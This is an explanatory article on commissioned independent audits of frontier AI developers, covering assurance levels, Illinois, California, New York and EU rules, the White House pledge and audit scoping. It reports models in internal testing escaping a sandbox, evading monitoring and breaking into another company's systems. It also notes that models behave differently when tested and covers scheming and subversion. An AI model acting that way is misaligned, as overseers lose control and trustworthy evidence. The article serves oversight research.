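# Independent third-party AI audits: scope, choice of auditor and access to the full report

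## What a commissioned AI audit is

In an independent AI audit, an outside body examines an AI company's systems, practices or safety claims against stated criteria and writes a conclusion that other people can rely on. Most such audits are commissioned, meaning that someone, usually the company being audited, hires the auditor. These audits are modelled on the yearly audit of company accounts, in which outside accountants inspect books that investors never see and give an opinion on them.

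Commissioned audits are new among developers of the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that audits meeting its demanding definition did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although it counts a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, by the non-profit evaluator METR, among the first at the lowest level of rigour. Six large companies have since promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But in September the journalist Krywko found that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

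### Parts and parties

The fullest vocabulary comes from accountants. Their general standard for checking things other than past financial results is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international rules. The standard covers computer systems, greenhouse-gas figures and compliance with a law. Every job of this kind has five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject, criteria, evidence and a written report.

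The subject of an AI audit is whatever the auditor examines, which may be one model, the safeguards around it, the company's security practices, or a written claim about any of these.

Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject, such as a law, a technical standard, the company's own safety policy or the exact wording of a claim. *The five elements*, a short guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the characteristics of suitable criteria. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. The IAASB expressly rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, which disqualifies a good deal of what AI companies publish about safety, such as "industry-leading safeguards".

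Evidence includes test results, system logs, internal documents and interviews with staff. According to IAASB, what the auditor observes directly is generally more reliable than what the auditor learns by asking, and evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

The conclusion is the auditor's judgement of the subject against the criteria. The written report contains the conclusion and the scope (the systems, practices, risks and period that the audit covers, and what it leaves out).

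The audited company is responsible for the subject of the audit, the auditor examines that subject, and the readers of the report use its conclusion to decide whether to buy, invest, insure or intervene. The audited company may be one of the readers but never the only one. The commissioning party, who hires the auditor, is a separate role even when the audited company fills it, because a regulator, an investor or a large customer could fill it instead. ICAEW adds that when a board brings in an outside firm to check on management, the board and management count as two parties even though they belong to the same company, which matters for AI companies with active boards.

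### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders lack almost all the information they need to judge an AI company's safety claims. The company holds the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the test logs, the incident records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a full description of how a safeguard catches questions about weapons would also help people get past it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more is not enough by itself, since much of the material should stay confidential and takes expertise to interpret. An auditor can examine the material inside the company and report a judgement without disclosing the material itself.

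The company being audited usually picks and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, so a reader who could not check the company's claim cannot easily check the auditor either. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments of AI developers as done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, with the developer able to influence timing, scope and publication. Assessors depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

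### One claim, audited several ways

Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot's model "refuses dangerous requests". An auditor couldn't test this claim because it doesn't specify which requests are dangerous, what counts as refusing, or how often the model must refuse. So the developer and the auditor agree on a more specific claim, that the model on sale on 1 October refuses at least 99% of 2,000 single requests, in English, for help with making chemical or biological weapons. The auditor sends the requests, and the model answers 12 and refuses the other 1,988, or 99.4%, so the claim holds.

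How much a customer can rely on this finding depends first on its scope, which is single requests typed into a chat window. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in one chat may still enable harm in another, or when a developer builds it into an agent that chains many tool calls over a long task. The same model could pass the chat audit and fail an audit of the developer's agent product on the same day, and both results would be correct.

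The 99.4% figure is worth little more than the developer's own word if the auditor had earlier helped design the refusal filter and the developer supplied the 2,000 requests, which it may also have used in training. It is real evidence if it comes from a firm that has no other ties to the developer and used requests the developer had never seen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about auditors who helped design the controls they audit and about narrow audits that customers mistake for broad endorsements. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but both concerns are valid regardless of that interest.

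A developer can mislead customers by publishing only part of a good audit. Suppose the auditor also tried 50 longer conversations, got usable answers in 30 of them, and noted in the report that these tests fell outside the agreed claim. The developer then publishes only the statement that independent auditors confirm the model refuses 99.4% of dangerous weapons requests. The figure is accurate, but a customer who reads only that statement will get the wrong idea of the product. If the contract also lets the developer withhold an unwelcome report, the customer cannot know whether there were earlier audits with worse results.

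### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates and other neighbours

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of virology questions or a simulated computer network to break into. It produces a measurement. An audit may draw on dozens of evaluations, but it also needs a criterion for how good is good enough, and a judgement on whether the version in the test matches the one in use. Accountants know the same distinction under another name. In what they call agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the facts, with no conclusion. (Usage varies here: Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover analysis of whole organisations, and call the confirming of one specific claim "verification".)

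Measurements can also mislead, because a model may behave better than usual when the user appears to be a tester. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer apparent AI-lab employees more cautiously and to reason at greater length.

In red-teaming, people attack a system by rephrasing and disguising their requests to get past its safeguards, and they list the failures they find. A single failure proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but finding none may only mean that the attackers lacked time or skill. Red-teaming is therefore valuable to an auditor for finding failures that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but it is not enough to judge the system as a whole.

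The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments of models into three groups by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing their design and reasoning. Others examine the same question with different methods, such as red-teaming. The third group provides the developer with expertise or staff. The Forum does not cover AI auditing, which needs to be distinguished from outside assessment because an expert who designs a biology test for a developer is helping with the developer's own assessment, even if the expert is independent in other respects.

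A certification is a yes-or-no decision that a product or organisation meets a fixed standard, and the holder gets a mark to display. The decision is often based on an audit, but the mark doesn't show the auditor's reasoning or reservations. Some products now combine an audit with a certification. Desai cites a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security, with a certificate for AI agents that requires new technical tests every quarter.

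Many companies have an internal audit department to evaluate and improve their governance, risk management and controls. These departments can see far more than an outside auditor, and they may have some independence from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues still consider them too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own, even where the company describes them as independent.

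Researchers also test AI products without asking the company, and academics often call this auditing too. The company does not choose them, pay them or edit their text, so they avoid the conflict of interest in a commissioned audit. But they see only what any user sees, so they cannot test a dangerous model that is used only inside the company. They may also fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for breaking the terms of service.

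Readers cannot reliably tell from a document's label which of these it is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for checks on a system's outcomes, usually after release, and "assurance" for broader work that also examines how people built the system. For accountants, an audit is one kind of assurance. The IAASB tells accountants to avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work. Outside accountancy, little stops a testing firm from calling an evaluation an "audit", so readers can check instead whether the document states a criterion and a conclusion measured against it.

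### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion should give its readers. Accountants offer two grades. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion outright. For limited assurance the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything turned up. Adapted from IAASB's model sentences to the invented chatbot, the two conclusions might read:

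- Reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the model met the stated refusal rate, in all material respects, on the requests described in this report."
- Limited assurance: "Based on the tests described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the model missed the stated refusal rate."

An auditor who looked in only a few places could honestly sign the second sentence, so the IAASB expects a limited assurance report to describe the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report usually would. The work must raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, but above that minimum, limited assurance can range almost up to reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same closing sentence can rest on very different amounts of checking.

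In the phrase "in all material respects", a fault is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. In company accounts, the threshold is often a sum of money. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, counting the failures is not enough, because 12 answers that repeat an encyclopaedia matter less than one that gives a working recipe. The auditor has to judge how serious each failure is.

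Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test samples, most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and a conclusion about a process covers only the period examined. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI systems change so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose a finer scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels that tie confidence to an audit's length, access and methods.

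### The steps in order

The commissioning party should settle most of the terms before the auditor sees any evidence, because once results start to arrive, the company has a reason to narrow the scope or tighten the rules on publication. The IAASB builds some of this into its rules for accountants. Before accepting the work, the auditor must expect to find suitable criteria and obtain the necessary evidence, and may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance because evidence later runs short. In practice the sequence is less rigid, since a good candidate for auditor may well object to the draft scope, and the parties then have to revisit it.

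1. Find the laws, contracts and public pledges that the audit has to satisfy.
2. Set the scope and the criteria.
3. Decide how deep the audit should go, and what access to systems, records and staff that depth requires.
4. Choose an auditor with the right competence and a method that others can inspect.
5. Agree the fee and the safeguards for the auditor's independence.
6. Agree who may redact the report, on what grounds, and who may publish it.
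7. Let the auditor gather and test the evidence, with freedom to widen the inquiry if something unexpected appears.
8. Give the company a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, after which the auditor settles the conclusion and writes the full report.
9. Send the full report to those entitled to it, and a fair summary to everyone else.
10. Fix what the auditor found, have the auditor check the fixes, and repeat the work when the system has changed enough to make the old conclusion unsafe.

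## Finding out which laws and pledges the audit must satisfy

Of the rules and promises aimed at developers of the most capable AI models, only an Illinois law obliges them to hire an independent auditor every year, and that duty starts in 2028. California has passed rules for auditors without making any developer use one. New York took an audit requirement out of its law, and Virginia ordered a study. A European Union code of practice calls for outside evaluators, and six companies have pledged to the White House to hire an auditor. (Other kinds of system have audit laws of their own, such as the EU's Digital Services Act for large online platforms and a New York City law for hiring software.)

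Most audits that developers commission today therefore have no legal minimum to meet, and the contract has to supply what the law does not.

| Instrument | Who must be audited, and on what | Start and frequency | Auditor and access | Who receives the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million, on compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Competent, with no financial interest in the developer; all materials reasonably necessary | The developer; the public and two state bodies get a redacted copy | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
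| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit duty | No rule | No rule | No audit duty to enforce |
| California SB 813 | Nobody; auditors may apply for state designation | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Designated auditors must be expert and independent; no rule on access | The state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Registered auditors, who must report gaps in access | The audited company | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
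| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody | No audit duty | No rule | No rule | No audit duty to enforce |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Study due 1 November 2026 | No rule | No rule | None |
| EU code of practice | Signatories give outside evaluators access to models with systemic risk | Rules since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Independent evaluators, with free access | The EU's AI Office; evaluators may also publish | Enforcement by the European Commission under the AI Act |
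| White House pledge | Six companies; subject not stated | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing | Not stated | Not stated | None |

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois House passed Senate Bill 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York had already put transparency and safety duties on large AI developers, and that Illinois went further by adding the audit.

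The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A company that only sells products built on someone else's model does not qualify. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from about the start of April.

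The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which mostly concerns the developer's "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

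The same section requires a transparency report with each new model, as well as regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit covers all of these requirements, but not the Act's separate rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, except where the framework deals with incidents.

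This audit checks compliance, so a company could pass it with an unsafe model. The Act requires a developer to describe how it sets its danger thresholds but does not say where they should lie, so a developer that follows a lax framework complies. Developers also have an incentive to write vague frameworks, which give the auditor poor criteria, because they can be penalised for breaking their own framework and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

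The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The Act does not name the standards, and AI auditing has no settled ones, so an auditor will probably have to borrow from accountants' general rules. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so either a light or a deep check might satisfy it.

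The Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the audited company from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depend on the audit's result. It did not expressly ban auditors from auditing a framework they helped to write, but the report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may forbid notes and copies. The access clause does not mention running tests on a model, and a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor who needs to run tests should therefore get that right written into the contract.

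The report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the names of the people who did the work, and how the auditor manages conflicts of interest
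- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The state has no express right to the full report, but the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

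A developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. These sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so bad publicity may well do more to enforce the duty than the fines. The Act sets deadlines for the developer to hire an auditor and to publish the finished report, but none for the auditor to finish. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law as a whole takes effect, a year before the audit duty, so a first statutory report is unlikely before 2028.

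### New York: the audit requirement that disappeared

New York nearly had a similar duty. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their safety and security protocols. The developer would have published the audit report with redactions and submitted it to the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

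The legislature then rewrote the Act. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version drops the audit requirement, in line with California's law. Large developers must still disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their work on catastrophic risk, but a developer that used none could simply report that. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Summaries of the RAISE Act written before the spring of 2026 may still list the audit.

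### California: rules for auditors, no duty to be audited

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the model for the laws in the other two states. It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, but it does not require an audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's November guide to carrying out SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then have the power to verify the companies' claims. In Illinois, by contrast, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays does the first check.

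The weak point of California's approach is its capacity to verify. Ziosi concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still to be made. Auditors will have little to test if the frameworks lack detail. The guide offers expert argument about a young law, without a record of results to draw on yet. Its contributors also have interests on several sides. One of its writers works at the evaluator Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

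In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved two newer statutes meant to increase the supply of auditors. The first, SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as they do not depend on the result.

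Nobody has to hire an IVO. The statute expressly rules out any duty to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Designated IVOs report every year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, methods, funding and governance, but these reports need not include their audit findings.

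A developer's main reason to get an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 may be legal defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause could encourage developers to buy audits, but it could also lead them to buy the narrowest audit that would still help them in court, which is a reason for the state to be strict about the standards.

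The second statute, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term includes any audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, whether or not the audit is compulsory. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required; CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts.

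If a developer voluntarily hired a firm in 2030 to check whether the developer follows its SB 53 framework, the firm would have to register, because state law requires the framework. A firm that only tested how often a chatbot refuses weapons requests might not have to register, unless the refusal rate was part of the framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes the ban as applying to any AI audit by an unregistered firm, but the statute is narrower.

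Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give the audited company a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including material gaps in access or evidence, and on the remedies for each deficiency. Requiring the auditor to report these gaps is valuable because a compliant report could not hide that the company had withheld records. But the bill does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor keeps it, with the supporting documentation, for at least ten years.

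The independence rules in AB 1405 are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors may not judge systems or controls that they materially helped to design or operate. During an audit, the people working on it may not negotiate for a job with the audited company, and nobody may audit work they were materially responsible for as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's standards.

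Registration sets a low standard. Applicants describe their services and methods and list any accreditations, but they need not have one, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General after giving it a chance to correct the violation. According to CalMatters, the public will also be able to report misconduct through the agency's website.

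Virginia is further behind. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), passed as HB 797, required a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission was to consider licensing only if it first recommended such a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. For now, HB 797 places no duty on any developer or auditor, but the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes as planned.

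### The European Union: outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

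The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), before releasing such a model, a signatory submits a report that documents external evaluations along with its own work.

Once the model is on the market, the signatory must also give a sufficient number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safeguards. It must publish how it selects evaluators, and it may not train on their inputs and outputs without consent. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and meet conditions such as handling sensitive data responsibly. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, and only elevated risk justifies a longer delay.

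For models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", the developer need not provide the special access or publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. This exemption spares low-risk models repeated testing, but it relies on a comparison between two models, and an outside evaluator might find a difference that the comparison missed.

All of this is evaluation, so a developer could satisfy this part of the code without ever commissioning an audit.

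The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and a draft regulation of March 2026 sets out how. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomes the draft's provisions on access. The Commission could get access to model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and it could order the developer to switch off logging that might track the tests. But the draft does not provide for publishing the results, and Uuk asks for redacted summaries. A commissioned auditor has none of these powers and gets only what the contract or another law provides.

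### The White House pledge

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The deadlines followed on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

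The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In the White House's list, companies commit only to hiring an external auditor. The list does not specify what the auditor will examine, what qualifications the auditor needs, how much access the company will give or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. A company could keep its pledge by signing a contract on 31 December for a two-week check of a single policy, or by commissioning an audit far more thorough than Illinois will require, and its announcement of the hire would look much the same either way.

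The deadlines create another difficulty, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their safety controls have to exist. An auditor needs suitable criteria from the start, and the most obvious ones may still be in draft. The parties could agree on other criteria for the first audit, such as the company's published safety framework, or use December's contract only to plan the audit and settle the scope in February. If they do neither, the company will be writing the criteria for its own audit after choosing the auditor.

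A developer that has signed the pledge and expects to fall under the Illinois law could use the Illinois terms as a minimum now. Those terms would give the auditor access to unredacted materials, require a signed report that states the method used, and set a 30-day limit for publishing a redacted copy. AB 1405's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would be a sensible addition. The developer may be able to reuse the work, since SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements.

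### Could federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal AI statute could therefore cancel the Illinois audit duty before it takes effect, or replace it with a weaker or stronger one. People were already arguing about pre-emption when New York passed the RAISE Act, as the title of Davis Wright Tremaine's article on the act shows. When California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney's office justified state action by saying that the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

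The White House accord does not override anything, because a voluntary promise by six companies has no force against a state statute.

Under the Illinois Act, the state's agency is to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that meets a list of conditions, including a requirement for independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated federal rules, and Illinois will treat it as compliant to the extent that it meets them. If it fails to meet them, it also violates the Illinois Act. The accord would be unlikely to qualify even if the administration reissued it as guidance, because it does not require audits and has no counterpart to the Act's rules on access, reporting and publication.

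A contract for an audit that will run into 2028 should allow for a change in the law. If its only stated purpose is compliance with the Illinois Act and Congress overrides that Act halfway through, the developer would have a reason to cancel just as the auditor starts to report findings. The contract can avoid this by naming the developer's own framework as a second set of criteria and by requiring that the audit be finished and reported whatever happens to the Act.

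## Setting the scope: what is examined and against which criteria

Where no law sets the scope and criteria of an audit, the developer and the auditor agree on them by contract. The developer has an interest in a narrow scope, because even an honest and competent auditor will report favourable findings if the weak parts of the business are excluded. Some developers also say what they want from an audit before it begins. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

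### One model, a product or the whole company

The smallest unit usually audited is one version of one model. The auditor sends it tasks and scores the answers, which takes little of the company's time and produces figures that are easy to compare. A product is a larger unit that adds instructions, filters, tools and permissions, which change what the model can do. An audit of the whole company also covers the models that only employees use, the computing hardware, and how people decide on releases and respond to warnings.

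Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should examine more than this, for three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company uses a model internally. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

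A July 2026 incident illustrates the first two points. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. An audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the internal controls that failed.

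Apollo Research also proposes a "training-run assessment", which is broader than an audit of a finished model but narrower than an audit of a whole company. An outside body examines intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs. The assessment could reveal how training produced an unwanted behavior, but not what employees later allow the model to do.

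### True findings that mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from examining too small or too simple a unit, such as one component, and treating the result as enough to judge the whole system or company. In their view, risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. In each of these four invented cases, the auditor's finding is true and the reader still gets the wrong idea:

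- A model gives wrong drug doses in 1 of 1,000 medical questions. The product built on it also reads web pages, some of them unreliable, and gets 40 of 1,000 wrong. A hospital that has seen only the model's score buys the product.
- Every model that a company released last year passed its safety tests. Its engineers spent three months working with a stronger model that never took the tests, because the company runs them only before a public release.
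- Only 12 employees can download a model's weights through the company's software. At the data centre, a contractor's technicians can remove the disks that hold the same weights.
- A safety committee has the written power to stop any release. It received the test results for the latest model a day after the model went on sale.

Either auditing a larger unit or plainly stating what the auditor left out would have prevented all four errors. The hospital mistakenly assumed that someone had tested the product.

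### Which risks to include

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits of frontier developers cover at least four categories of risk, all harms directly traceable to what a company did or failed to do.

Intentional misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation or weapons development. Unintended system behaviour covers systems that act in ways neither developers nor users wanted, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files. This includes models that pursue their own goals, which some other classifications treat separately. Information security covers theft of model weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the systems themselves. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interaction with AI and fit none of the other categories, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm.

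To check the list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that did little harm and those that didn't involve frontier systems, such as incidents with self-driving cars. This is decent evidence that the list fits the harms people report, but it provides little evidence about harms that stay inside a company, since those seldom reach a public log. The list leaves out slow changes in society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because no single company's actions account for them.

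Anyone who commissions an audit and takes the list of risks straight from a law or a company policy will miss some risks. The comparison below dates from January 2026, before New York amended its act and Illinois passed one.

| Risk category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
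| Unintended system behaviour | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

The Illinois law has a similar gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only large single incidents. Harm done by a chatbot to thousands of users one at a time would not count, so a developer whose main product is a companion chatbot should itself add social harms to the audit's scope.

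### The period

A scope statement should give both the months whose records the auditor will read and the days on which the auditor will run tests. For example, a company could have excellent records for the spring but a new, untested model by the time the auditor arrives in June.

Whoever picks the dates also has some influence on the result. Charnock and colleagues list four options for timing: when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses. Their paper concerns embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with access much like an employee's. For these they recommend continuous work, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a material change. Where that isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic reviews that last as long as the work requires.

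Brundage and colleagues would time each review according to how fast its subject changes. An auditor can examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. For a small developer that can afford only one audit a year, those conditions may be the most useful part of the proposal, because a customer can check whether they still hold.

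### Law, standard, policy or claim

The same evidence can lead to opposite conclusions under different criteria. Suppose a developer's monitoring software raised 50 serious alerts about its AI agents last quarter. Staff reviewed 47 of them within a day and took more than a week to review the other three. If the law only requires the developer to describe its review process, the developer complies. If the developer's own policy promises "prompt" review, the auditor and the developer can disagree about what "prompt" means. If the claim under audit is that staff reviewed every serious alert within 24 hours, the claim is false.

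Laws and technical standards allow readers to compare companies. A company's own policy is usually available at once, but the company decided how demanding and precise to make it. A specific claim can be far more exact, but only on the point it covers.

For each category of risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, because an auditor limited to the company's preferred tests is unlikely to find what those tests miss. They also want protection against gaming, such as training a model on the test questions.

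#### Scoping by claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) centres evaluation on the developer's claims about safety, which the outside evaluator tries to verify or falsify. The principles cover only the risk that people lose control of AI because of "scheming", where a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. In these claims, "subversion" means an attempt to undermine the mechanisms that keep the model or its successors aligned and under control.

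- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to subvert.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning that leads to subversion.

An auditor would need different evidence for each claim. Checking the claim about training would require the training data and rewards, which no outsider can see. A single proven attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but the auditor could confirm it only with records of all that use and a reliable way to recognise subversion in them. Finding no subversion in those records is therefore weak evidence unless the claim about detection is also true.

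Scoping an audit by claims gives the auditor a clear question with a clear answer, which may be no. The drawback is that a company can make only the claims it expects the audit to confirm. Apollo reduces this problem by naming the claims in advance for all developers, so readers can notice if a company declines to make one. Claims still direct the auditor towards problems somebody has already thought of, so the auditor also needs time to follow up surprises.

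### Company-wide or narrow

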